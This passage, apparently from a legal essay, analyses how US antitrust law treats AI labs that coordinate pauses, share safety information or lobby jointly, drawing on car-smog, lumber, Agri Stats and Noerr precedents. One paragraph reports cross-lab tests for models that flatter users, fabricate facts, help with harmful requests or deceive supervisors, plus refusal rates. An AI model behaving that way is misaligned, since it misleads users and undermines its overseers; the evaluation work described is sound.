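The closest American precedent on agreements to limit technical progress concerns car exhaust. In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a major source of smog. The carmakers signed an agreement in 1955 to share patents and technical data on pollution controls, and the federal government encouraged them to work together. But under this arrangement no company could publish its development data or offer a new device to the public unless the others agreed.

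In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Time reported that year that one of the devices was a $5 to $10 part that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. The carmakers fitted it to all new cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

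The government also accused executives of lying when they said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the complaint, the companies did so only because outside firms had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. Critics of antitrust law now make a similar argument about AI safety.

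No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the civil suit ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The companies refused to admit liability, the judge recounts in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. He rejected attempts by several states and cities to block the settlement. They had wanted a judgment or an admission to use in their own suits for triple damages.

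Those suits failed as well. An appeals court rejected the damages claims, leaving a demand that the carmakers pay to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the trial judge assumed that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices they could readily have produced, but he still dismissed 34 suits. He wrote that smog might be a public nuisance, but that antitrust remedies exist to restore competition, not to clean the air as the plaintiffs asked. The appeals court agreed in 1976, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*.

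The subscribers in *Buist* are better placed than the cities were because they bought the product that the companies allegedly agreed not to improve, and they complain that it is worth less.

The settlement's terms are a useful guide for labs, although a consent decree binds only the companies that sign it. A revised version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the carmakers from agreeing to limit the development of pollution controls, delay their installation, or otherwise restrain a company's own decision about when to install them. It still allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. By analogy, labs could develop safety tests together, but each would have to decide for itself when to release a model.

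The carmakers allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas the labs would be delaying something they consider dangerous. This difference would matter a great deal to the public and perhaps to a prosecutor, but *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to use as a defence. A closer parallel to the carmakers' alleged conduct would be an agreement that no lab will introduce an expensive new safeguard until its rivals are ready to do the same. Joint safety programmes can easily turn into such agreements, and the European Commission later penalised German carmakers for something similar.

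### Arguments for the rule of reason

A lab that wants a court to apply the rule of reason has to explain how its agreement could help competition. One way is to present the limit as an ancillary restraint. *Professional Engineers* traces this idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case. The seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time, and the promise was lawful because it made the bakery worth buying.

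Two labs that test each other's unreleased models could agree not to release those models until the tests are finished. If they also agreed to delay models that neither was testing, they could not give the testing as the reason for that delay.

Labs could also argue that a joint standard makes their products more trustworthy. A hospital or a bank cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, and it has good reason to doubt the seller's claims. If all the labs used the same tests and published the results, customers could compare models, and the labs would have to compete harder on safety.

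The Supreme Court accepted a somewhat similar argument in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979). Thousands of composers had licensed their songs together for a single fee, which was literally price fixing. But customers were buying immediate access to all the songs, which no composer could have offered alone. A safety certificate that means the same thing for every leading model is arguably also a product no lab can offer alone.

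A related argument treats safety as part of quality. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court listed safety among the things that competition improves, so a court could count it as a benefit to competition if an agreement gave customers safer models or helped them make better-informed choices. The argument is weaker for an agreement to slow development. If the labs say that customers would buy dangerous models unless the labs prevented it, they are making the same kind of argument that the Court rejected from the engineers and the dentists.

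An economist would object that markets supply too little safety when accidents harm people outside the transaction. This is true of AI, but the Court refused to consider the argument for engineering, where it was also true because most people who cross a bridge did not hire its designer.

The labs could argue that safety limits protect competition because a catastrophe would destroy the market for everyone. In *Appalachian Coals v. United States* (1933), the Court allowed struggling coal producers to sell through a joint agency during the Depression. But later price-fixing decisions undermined most of its reasoning, and a lab would have difficulty proving that a particular training run threatened the whole market.

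### Felstead's analysis of a coordinated pause

Felstead applies these rules to *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops developing it and similar models, and the other labs are told and stop work on similar models too. Nobody publishes related research during the pause. The labs resume once they have investigated the problem and met certain safety thresholds.

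The legal risk depends on what makes the labs stop. Felstead sees little risk if they stop voluntarily under public pressure, and none if a law requires it. A contract between the labs carries the most risk, because a court might treat it as a naked output restriction and apply the per se rule.

If the labs instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, Felstead thinks they could make a respectable case for being judged under the rule of reason, provided the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. He compares this arrangement to the common rules of a sports league. A federal statute protects some joint research from the per se rule, but he warns that it may not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products.

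Felstead doubts that the labs could rely on safety as a justification, even under the rule of reason. But he allows that a court might be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people not party to any transaction.

The comparison with sports may overstate the labs' case. A football team cannot play without an opponent, but any lab can release a model without its rivals' cooperation. In *Alston* the colleges lost partly because the games could be played without the limits on athletes' benefits. The labs would have to identify something that customers can get only because of the pause, and the best candidate is a model with a credible safety certificate. Offering certified models might justify holding back a model until it is certified, but it would not obviously justify stopping a lab whose model already has been.

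Other antitrust specialists are less concerned than Felstead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection, and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). According to the Chamber, the most common view was that existing law is adequate, though guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle "legitimate cooperation", but added that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

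Another objected that courts would then have to weigh harm to competition against benefits of a different kind, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. This objection seems right for an agreement that only slows development. It is weaker against joint testing, which can give customers better information.

### *Texas v. BlackRock*

An antitrust case over coal raises a similar problem with a different public purpose. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest fund managers, in federal court in eastern Texas. All three own shares in competing coal companies, including about 30% of Peabody Energy between them. The states allege that the fund managers used these holdings to press the companies to produce less coal, and that this raised energy prices.

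Much of the evidence for a common plan is public. All three managers had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members pledged to support the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that presses large polluters to reduce emissions. The managers deny that they agreed to cut coal output.

The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025. They argued that reducing carbon emissions is not a defence, just as it would not be for airlines that fixed prices and flew less as a result. In August, Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the case to proceed, dismissing only some state-law claims. He found it plausible that the managers had acted together, given their public commitments and their later dealings with the coal companies. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for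 $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted limits on how it uses its shares to influence companies. BlackRock and State Street did not join that settlement.

Kernodle's ruling shows that a coalition's public pledges can help plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss, even when nobody has pledged to cut output by a particular amount. The labs' statements about pacing are just as imprecise. The ruling does not establish that a climate coalition broke the law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The case also shows that state attorneys general will bring an antitrust suit against a cause they oppose politically, and a coordinated slowdown of AI would have many opponents.

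The coal case is an inexact parallel for the labs because the states accuse shareholders of steering the coal companies, and they base part of their case on section 7 of the Clayton Act, which restricts share acquisitions. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an investor that held stakes in several labs and pressed all of them to slow down.

### Four versions of one plan

Suppose the four companies in *Buist* believe nobody should build much more capable models until researchers have better ways of controlling them. They could act on this belief in several ways.

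Competing labs could simply promise one another not to start any training run above a certain size for a year. A court would probably apply the per se rule, mainly because the promise is not part of any joint project and so the agreement does nothing but limit competition. The labs could cite *Alston* to argue that courts have no experience with such pauses. If this persuaded the judge to use the rule of reason, the labs would still have to show a benefit to competition, and the benefit they care about is safety, which *Professional Engineers* excludes as a justification.

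A pause triggered by a failed evaluation is easier to defend, but it is harder to predict which legal test a court would apply. There is a serious risk that a court would apply the per se rule if the labs sign a contract with each other, while using an independent auditor would improve their chances of getting the rule of reason. The agreement is hardest to defend when it restricts labs whose models have not failed an evaluation. Suppose that Anthropic's model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. Anthropic can stop work on it without raising an antitrust problem, but the agreement would also stop Google from developing a similar model that had passed the same evaluation.

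The plaintiffs could suggest a less restrictive rule, under which Google hears about the failure, checks its own model for the same problem and decides for itself what to do. The labs would have to explain why this would not be enough. They might argue that the tests are unreliable and can miss a danger that similar models share. That is a reasonable technical argument, but it would require a lot of evidence.

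The companies could instead adopt a common safety standard and have a third party check every new model against it. The rule of reason would probably apply, because the standard gives customers information they could not easily get otherwise. The pass mark is the weakest point, because if no model more capable than today's could pass, the standard would amount to a pause and a court would probably treat it as one. The companies might also choose tests that suit their own methods and keep smaller rivals out. Or they might agree not to do more than the standard requires, which would resemble what the government alleged in the smog case.

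Labs that agree not to release any model without a certificate add to their antitrust risk, because the agreement takes the choice away from customers. The risk would be lower if the labs could still sell models without one, clearly labelled as uncertified. But labels would not protect people harmed by a model that someone else chose to buy.

Finally, the companies could publish a standard that each lab may adopt or ignore. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to follow the standard, and a court would judge the joint work of writing it under the rule of reason. The main legal risk is that the labs have a private understanding that everyone will adopt it. The practical weakness is that a lab can ignore the standard and pull ahead, so a cautious lab has no more assurance than before.

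## Sharing information between competing labs

A lab that follows a voluntary safety standard cannot tell whether its rivals will do the same. Asking them what they are training and when they plan to release it carries legal risk, because the answers would be competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts that help rivals predict each other's actions. Companies can break section 1 by exchanging such information even if they make no other agreement. Labs take much less risk when they warn each other about a new way of tricking models into helping criminals, but safety findings that also reveal a lab's plans are harder to judge.

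### Two ways an exchange can be unlawful

Exchanging information can be evidence of a wider agreement. If three labs shared their training schedules and then all postponed their next training runs, a court could treat the exchange as a plus factor and infer that they had agreed to wait. The per se rule might then apply to that agreement.

The exchange can also be an unreasonable restraint in itself. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), filed in a private case against pork producers, explains that competitors who agree to exchange sensitive information are already acting together within the meaning of section 1, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that they agreed on prices or output. The plaintiff must still show that the exchange tends to harm competition, because courts judge these claims under the rule of reason. Higher prices or worse products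 would be direct evidence of harm. The plaintiff can also show that the companies have market power and that the exchange is likely to harm competition.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' hardest task is to prove that four companies committed to slowing down. If discovery showed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told each other their training plans during the weeks of joint work that Chris Lehane confirmed, the subscribers could try to add a claim about the exchange itself. For that claim, they would not need to find a commitment in anyone's posts, but they would lose the advantages of the per se rule and have to prove harm.

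### The precedents, from lumber to salaries

The Supreme Court's first major case on the subject was *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921). An association of 365 hardwood producers, with about a third of the country's output, collected detailed reports of its members' sales, stocks, production and price lists, and shared the results only with members. It also asked them how much they expected to produce in the coming months, and its manager repeatedly warned them against overproduction. Prices rose sharply. The association had no rule fixing prices or quotas, but the Court inferred an agreement to restrict production. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge".

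In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found no antitrust violation in a trade association's sharing of business data among competitors. The association's 22 members made most of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. It circulated average costs, freight rates, and figures on stocks and past sales. By the time of the case, it no longer showed which company had reported which figure, and it gave the statistics to trade journals and the government. The members did not charge uniform prices, and they usually charged less than producers outside the association.

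In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the exchange was much less organised. Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. A company would ask a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same in return. The companies did this irregularly, and any of them could stop. Although prices were falling and new producers were entering the market, the Court ruled against the companies because it thought prices would have fallen further if the sellers had been less sure of one another's offers.

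In *United States v. Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers said they called competitors to check that discounts those competitors had reportedly offered were real. A separate law restricts price discrimination but lets a seller offer one customer a discount to match a competitor's offer. The Supreme Court rejected the manufacturers' defence because a seller needs only a good-faith belief that the competing offer exists and can form one without calling the competitor. A lab that says it must question its rivals to comply with a safety law should expect a judge to ask whether it could have complied without them.

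The manufacturers' criminal convictions were nonetheless overturned, because the trial judge had told the jury to presume criminal intent if the calls affected prices. The Court added that exchanging price data is not illegal per se and can sometimes make a market more efficient. It told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to pay. Fourteen oil companies, which allegedly employed 80% to 90% of the industry's managers and technical staff, compared salaries through regular surveys and meetings. A consultant combined the data so that each reported figure covered at least three companies. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. The appeals court was concerned that the companies exchanged current salaries and future salary budgets, that they discussed the results at meetings,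 and that employees could not see the data. Labs that compare what they pay researchers could face a similar claim.

### The health-care safety zone and its withdrawal

For many years companies had numerical conditions to follow. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC said that, except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge an exchange of price or cost data between hospitals or other providers if

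- a third party, such as a consultant or trade association, ran the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic; and
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, and readers could not identify anyone's figures.

Lawyers in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that software had made old and combined data more revealing than the agencies had expected when they wrote the conditions.

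The withdrawal did not make such exchanges illegal, and the safety zone had never stopped private plaintiffs from suing. The four companies in *Buist* could not have used the safety zone among themselves because it required five contributors. The agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024.

### Agri Stats and RealPage

The government's recent cases concern companies that collect data from competitors and send it back to them in a useful form. Agri Stats did this for meat processors. The participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US chicken sales, 90% of turkey sales and 80% of pork sales, according to *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* by the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group.

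The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes how the service worked. Agri Stats took prices, costs and output directly from the processors' accounting systems, audited them, and sent out reports that were sometimes less than two weeks old. A processor could see where it ranked on price for a particular cut, for example fifth out of six, and how much more it could earn by charging the national average. Supermarkets and restaurants wanted to buy the reports too, but Agri Stats refused to sell to them.

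The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut one it had marked as high. He also estimated that after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports following private lawsuits, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, allowing for other influences. No court has tested these estimates at trial.

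On 24 February 2026 the judge refused to decide the Agri Stats case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties announced a settlement on 7 May, eleven days before the trial was due to start. The Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened a 60-day comment period on 5 June. As of early December there appears to be no public report that the judge has entered the final judgment, but an interim order already requires Agri Stats to follow the proposed judgment's terms.

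Agri Stats must end its sales reports. It can still report costs and production, but mostly as industry averages that outsiders can also buy, and a monitor will check its compliance.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' private lease data to recommend rents to their competitors. The Justice Department says the settlement bars the software from using rivals' non-public data when it calculates a rent, and requires non-public data used to train the underlying models to be at least 12 months old. A July 2026 Justice Department filing refers to the final judgment as entered, so the settlement has taken effect.

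The case against the landlords has gone on longer. The court entered a final judgment against one of them, LivCor, by 1 July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). Another landlord, Willow Bridge, agreed five days later to settle and to help the government pursue its claims against the remaining defendants.

These settlements contain the most recent numerical limits that the government has accepted.

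| Arrangement | Minimum contributors | Largest contributor | Minimum age of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care safety zone (withdrawn) | 5 | 25% | Over 3 months |
| Agri Stats cost and production reports | 3 | 70% | 45 days on average; 90 days after a production decision |
| New categories in price reports by an Agri Stats subsidiary | 5 | 50% | Not stated |
| RealPage model training | Not stated | Not stated | 12 months |

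The contributor limits for Agri Stats apply to statistics that cover at least half of sales of chicken, pork or turkey. They seem looser than the old safety zone, but they come with the monitor and the duty to sell to outsiders. They also bind only the company that signed them, so a lab would gain no protection by copying them.

Defendants have sometimes won these cases. In 2023 a federal judge in Chicago rejected private plaintiffs' information-sharing claim about chicken after their own expert conceded that the exchange was only "high-level". The Justice Department considers that ruling a poor guide. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), filed in a case about turkey, it argued that exchanges are not "presumptively lawful" and that combined data can also harm competition. In October the judge in the turkey case sent some claims against Tyson and another company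 to trial and ruled for other defendants, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

### What makes an exchange risky for labs

The Justice Department objects to information exchanges that make competitors easier to observe. Its statement on Agri Stats describes three dangers. Competition can weaken without any collusion, because a company that expects its rivals to notice and match a price cut may not bother to make one. Companies that already collude can use the data to detect cheating on their agreement, and others may be more tempted to start colluding.

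People who worry about an AI race want something close to the first of these effects. If a lab knows that no rival will release a stronger model before spring, it can spend two more months on testing, but a court could describe it as competing less hard because it had seen its rivals' schedules. The benefit to safety is also uncertain. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers and found that the danger increased as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up.

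Market structure counts against the leading labs because only a few companies can build the most capable models, so each lab's plans matter to all the others. In a market with hundreds of small sellers, one seller gains little from learning another's plans. The labs can reply that their products differ more than cardboard boxes do, which makes coordination harder, and that new models keep changing which lab leads.

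Information about the future is usually more sensitive than information about the past. But past data stays sensitive for longer in an industry that makes decisions slowly. The Justice Department points out that data several months old may still be current if companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year. A training run can also last for months, so a 90-day-old schedule could describe a model that the lab is still training, and the old three-month rule would have given customers little protection.

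Combining the figures helps only if enough companies contribute. Suppose three labs report what they are spending on their next training runs, and a consultant tells them that the average is $4 billion. A lab spending $3 billion can work out that the other two are spending $9 billion between them. If only two labs took part, each would know the other's exact figure. Combined figures can be harmful even when nobody can trace them to individual contributors. In *North Texas Specialty Physicians v. FTC* (2008), a doctors' group asked its members what fees they would accept in future and told them the average, the median and the most common answer. An appeals court held this unlawful, along with the group's other conduct.

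Sharing accurate data carries more antitrust risk than sharing rumours, because competitors can act on accurate data. This complicates the design of a verified pause, since the audits that make the labs' reports trustworthy also make the reports more useful for coordination.

Courts are more lenient about public information. The flooring makers published their statistics and won, while the lumber producers and the oil companies kept theirs private. A Justice Department official announcing the Agri Stats settlement called it a "significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the rest of the market. This test is sensible for prices but works badly for security flaws, because keeping an unfixed flaw secret protects a lab's customers from attackers.

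### Ranking what labs might share

No court has ranked the kinds of information that AI labs exchange, but the precedents suggest roughly this order, from least to most risky.

| Information | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Low | They explain how to test a model and need not describe anyone's products or plans |
| Vulnerabilities | Low | They are technical, and customers benefit if every lab fixes them |
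| Misuse reports | Low to moderate | They help to stop attackers but may identify customers |
| Incident reports | Low to moderate | They concern past events but may mention a model still in training |
| Dangerous-capability results | Moderate | They are safer for released models, which rivals can test themselves |
| Results from unreleased models | Moderate to high | They show how good a rival's next product will be |
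| Compute plans | High | They reveal future capacity and the likely size of future models |
| Training schedules | High | They show when a rival's next model could be ready |
| Unannounced release dates | Very high | They tell a lab how long it can wait before it has to respond |
| Future prices and customer discounts | Highest | A court could infer price fixing |

Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical from commercial information. The firm, which invests in AI start-ups, told the agencies that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". It wanted explicit protection for sharing technical and defensive information, such as methods of making a model leak its training data or bypass its safety measures. But it opposed protection for companies with market power in concentrated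 industries, a restriction that could exclude the largest labs. The firm has an obvious interest in excluding those labs, because its start-ups compete with them. The distinction is still a good one, and more cautious lawyers would probably accept it.

A safety warning can also contain commercially sensitive information. Suppose a lab warns its rivals that its new model can design a dangerous virus. The warning may help them test their own models in time, but they also learn that the new model exists, that it is unusually good at biology, and that its release may be delayed. The lab could reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out the model's name, its scores and the date of the next training run. The test and a description of the danger would be enough for the rivals to check their own systems.

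Even low-risk sharing could weaken competition. The Justice Department notes that companies have less reason to invest in inventing an efficient method if rivals can quickly copy it. A lab might spend heavily on a better safeguard in the hope of winning cautious customers, and it would lose that advantage by giving the safeguard away. This is usually a weak argument against sharing, because the safeguard protects more people if every lab uses it. The argument would be stronger against an agreement that *required* the labs to share every safety improvement, since each could then wait for the others to do the work.

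### What the labs share now

Competing labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so an outsider cannot easily judge it against the factors above. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum.

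The best-documented exchange took place outside the Forum, in the summer of 2025. OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of its external safeguards so the other could test its models properly. The tests covered, among other things, whether the models made up facts, flattered users, helped with harmful requests or tried to deceive the people supervising them. In one set of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

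The companies published their findings that August. Customers could read the same results as the rivals and could already use all the models, which made the exchange about as safe under antitrust law as a comparison of two competitors' products can be. Testing only released models also limited the safety benefit, because the tests could only find problems in models the public was already using. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but each lab would see the other's next product before customers did.

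Labs have gone less far in sharing information about distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk and using them to train a cheaper imitation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. One lab may see only part of such a campaign, but several labs could recognise the same operator by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. They could also compare hashed prompts, coded versions that let two labs check whether they received the same request without showing each other the text.

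But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even when discussing how to spot the copying and had kept them from discussing how to stop it, Just Security reports. He speaks for an industry that would like more legal protection, and the article comes from people who helped develop a bill that would provide some.

The two conversations Meserole described differ legally. A list of suspicious network addresses would do little to help one American lab predict another's prices or releases. Countering distillation, however, could mean jointly refusing to serve certain customers or jointly delaying a model to prevent copying, and either agreement would itself be a restraint on competition. The developers who copy the models also compete with the labs, often at lower prices. A court might therefore ask whether the labs were protecting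 security, their own sales, or both.

### The usual guards and how they fail

Suppose three labs want to compare how much their unreleased models would help someone make a biological weapon. Their lawyers would probably set up the information exchange in five steps, each of which can fail.

The lawyers would begin by writing down the purpose of the exchange and listing what the researchers may and may not discuss. The researchers could describe test questions and types of failure, but not release dates, training plans or customers. The list may still let sensitive information through if the lawyers don't understand the technology well enough. For example, a lawyer might allow a chart of test scores at different stages of training without realising that an experienced researcher could use it to estimate when training will finish. Legal review also takes time, which researchers may not have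 if they have found a flaw that attackers could soon exploit.

Every meeting would then have a written agenda, a lawyer in the room and accurate minutes. If someone raises a forbidden subject, the others should object, leave if the person continues, and have the minutes record it. These precautions don't cover conversations over dinner or on private messaging apps. A plaintiff can also use the minutes as evidence, and a lawyer's presence does not make an unlawful discussion lawful. The government takes meetings seriously. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge describes a settlement that bars the landlord from RealPage's user groups and committees. If the landlord attends one anyway, it must report what happened within 30 days.

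Instead of showing each other their raw results, the labs could send them to an independent body that would report only the combined findings. With three labs, the combined scores might still reveal too much, as in the $4 billion example. The body might do better to report that at least one model had failed a particular test and describe the failure. But the body can also pass sensitive information between competitors itself. Agri Stats and RealPage were both third parties, and Agri Stats employed consultants who showed processors which products they could charge more for. METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need strict rules about what its staff may share with one company about the other.

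Each lab would also restrict the information to a "clean team" of employees who don't decide on prices or releases. Companies planning a merger often use clean teams so that a few of the buyer's employees can study the seller's prices without sharing them with the buyer's sales staff. Clean teams suit safety information less well, because if a rival's results suggest that a lab's own model is dangerous, the people who decide on its release need to know. The clean team could tell them to run an extra test without explaining where the idea came from, but in a small company they might guess the source.

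After the exchange, each lab should decide for itself what to do and record its reasons at the time. One may delay its model, another may add a safeguard, and the third may conclude that its model is safe enough to release. Different decisions are good evidence of independence, but the labs cannot arrange to differ without coordinating again. If the danger is real, all three may sensibly decide to wait, and a plaintiff would then use their matching decisions, made shortly after a private exchange of sensitive results, to argue that they had agreed on a pause.

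## Joint letters and lobbying

Rival labs that think they should all slow down can ask the government to require it. Under the US doctrine of Noerr-Pennington immunity, joint attempts to persuade government do not break antitrust law, even if the companies want a law that would reduce competition. The immunity covers only the attempt to persuade, so companies can still be sued over a letter in which they also make promises to each other.

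### The railroads and the truckers

By the 1950s, American railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks. Twenty-four of them hired a public relations firm to campaign for lower weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement of traffic laws. The firm wrote much of the material but made it look like the work of independent civic groups. After the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, 41 trucking companies and their trade association sued the railroads for triple damages.

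The truckers won in the lower courts. The trial judge found that the railroads wanted only to destroy the truckers as competitors and had deceived officials. The truckers had used front groups too, but the judge excused them because they were mostly defending themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961).

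The Court gave two main reasons. First, it read the Sherman Act as a law about business, not politics. If a valid law restrains trade, the legislature is responsible for the restraint, and legislators need to hear from the people a law would affect. Second, the Bill of Rights protects the right to petition the government, and the Court would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to restrict that right.

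The Court held that a selfish motive did not make the campaign an antitrust violation. People who stand to gain from a law often supply much of the information that governments rely on, so a rule that silenced them would leave officials less well informed. The justices considered the use of front groups unethical but irrelevant to antitrust. They treated the damage to the truckers' reputation with their customers as an incidental effect of trying to change the law.

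Frontier labs that ask for regulation face similar suspicions. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) describes critics who think that anyone advocating AI regulation wants to keep competitors out or exaggerate what the products can do. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement on pacing, believes that the other signers he knows are sincere. *Noerr* would protect them even if they were insincere.

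*Antitrust and Corruption*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that the immunity has grown broader than the Constitution can justify and that the Supreme Court should overrule *Noerr*. Labs can rely on the doctrine for now, though, because lower courts must follow it until the Court does so.

### Lobbying officials, agencies and courts

The other half of the doctrine's name comes from *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal operators of conspiring to drive small operators out of business. Among other things, the union and the operators had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. A jury awarded the small company $90,000 in damages, before tripling.

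The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even if the companies intend to eliminate competition or the lobbying is part of a wider scheme that breaks the law. The small company could not recover losses caused by the Secretary's decision.

A footnote in *Pennington* allows a judge to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose and character of other conduct, if it is relevant and not unduly prejudicial. This matters in *Buist v. Anthropic* because the subscribers built their case almost entirely from public statements. The defendants can argue that the executives' requests for government action in those statements cannot themselves be the offence, but the subscribers could still use the requests to explain what the labs were trying to achieve in their private talks.

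In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court extended the immunity to petitions before agencies and courts, but allowed the lawsuit to continue. The plaintiffs, trucking companies that needed operating licences, alleged that their competitors had agreed to oppose nearly every application, whatever its merits. The competitors allegedly paid for this through a fund to which each contributed monthly in proportion to its income, and made sure that applicants knew about the plan. If so, the aim was to make applying so expensive that nobody would try.

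The Court also treated lies told to an agency or a court more severely than lies told in politics. Appeals courts disagree about how far this distinction goes. In *Chatom v. Merck* (2025), plaintiffs suing the drug company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the immunity covers every misrepresentation to the government. If Congress created an agency to license AI models, a lab that gave it false test results about the danger of a competitor's model would take a bigger antitrust risk than one that exaggerated the same danger to a senator.

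### Sham petitions

Companies lose antitrust immunity for lobbying if their petition is a sham. The Supreme Court explained this exception most clearly in *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991). A company that controlled more than 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, faced a new competitor. The incumbent's majority owner was a friend of the mayor and other council members, and the company had given money and free billboard space to their campaigns. The city then restricted new billboards. This hurt the newcomer much more than the incumbent, which already had plenty.

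The Court held that the lobbying was not a sham, because the company really wanted the restrictions. The sham exception applies when someone uses the governmental process to harm a competitor and does not care about the outcome. The classic example is filing a baseless objection to a rival's licence just to cause delay. The Court also refused to make another exception for companies that conspire with officials, since almost any successful lobbying involves an official agreeing with a lobbyist. Bribery is still a crime under other laws.

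A lab's lobbying for strict licensing is not a sham if the lab wants the licensing law, even if it wants the law because small competitors could not afford to comply. In *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, Elhauge (1992) wrote that *Omni* and two other then-recent decisions had drastically shrunk the sham and conspiracy exceptions.

For lawsuits, the Court set out a two-step test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Hollywood studios had sued a hotel operator that rented films on videodisc to its guests. The studios lost, and the operator claimed that their copyright suit had been a sham. Under the test, a court asks:

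1. Was the lawsuit objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win?
2. If so, did the company sue in order to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation itself?

A judge considers motive only if the suit fails the first step. The studios had a plausible legal argument, so they kept their immunity.

This test is hard to apply to a long series of filings, some of which may have merit by chance. *Free Markets and Free Speech* (Patel, 2024) describes a split among the appeals courts over when to use this test and when to use the approach in *California Motor Transport*. The Ninth Circuit asks whether someone has filed a series of cases without regard to their merits. In 1994 it found no sham where unions had won 15 of 29 proceedings.

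### The packed vote

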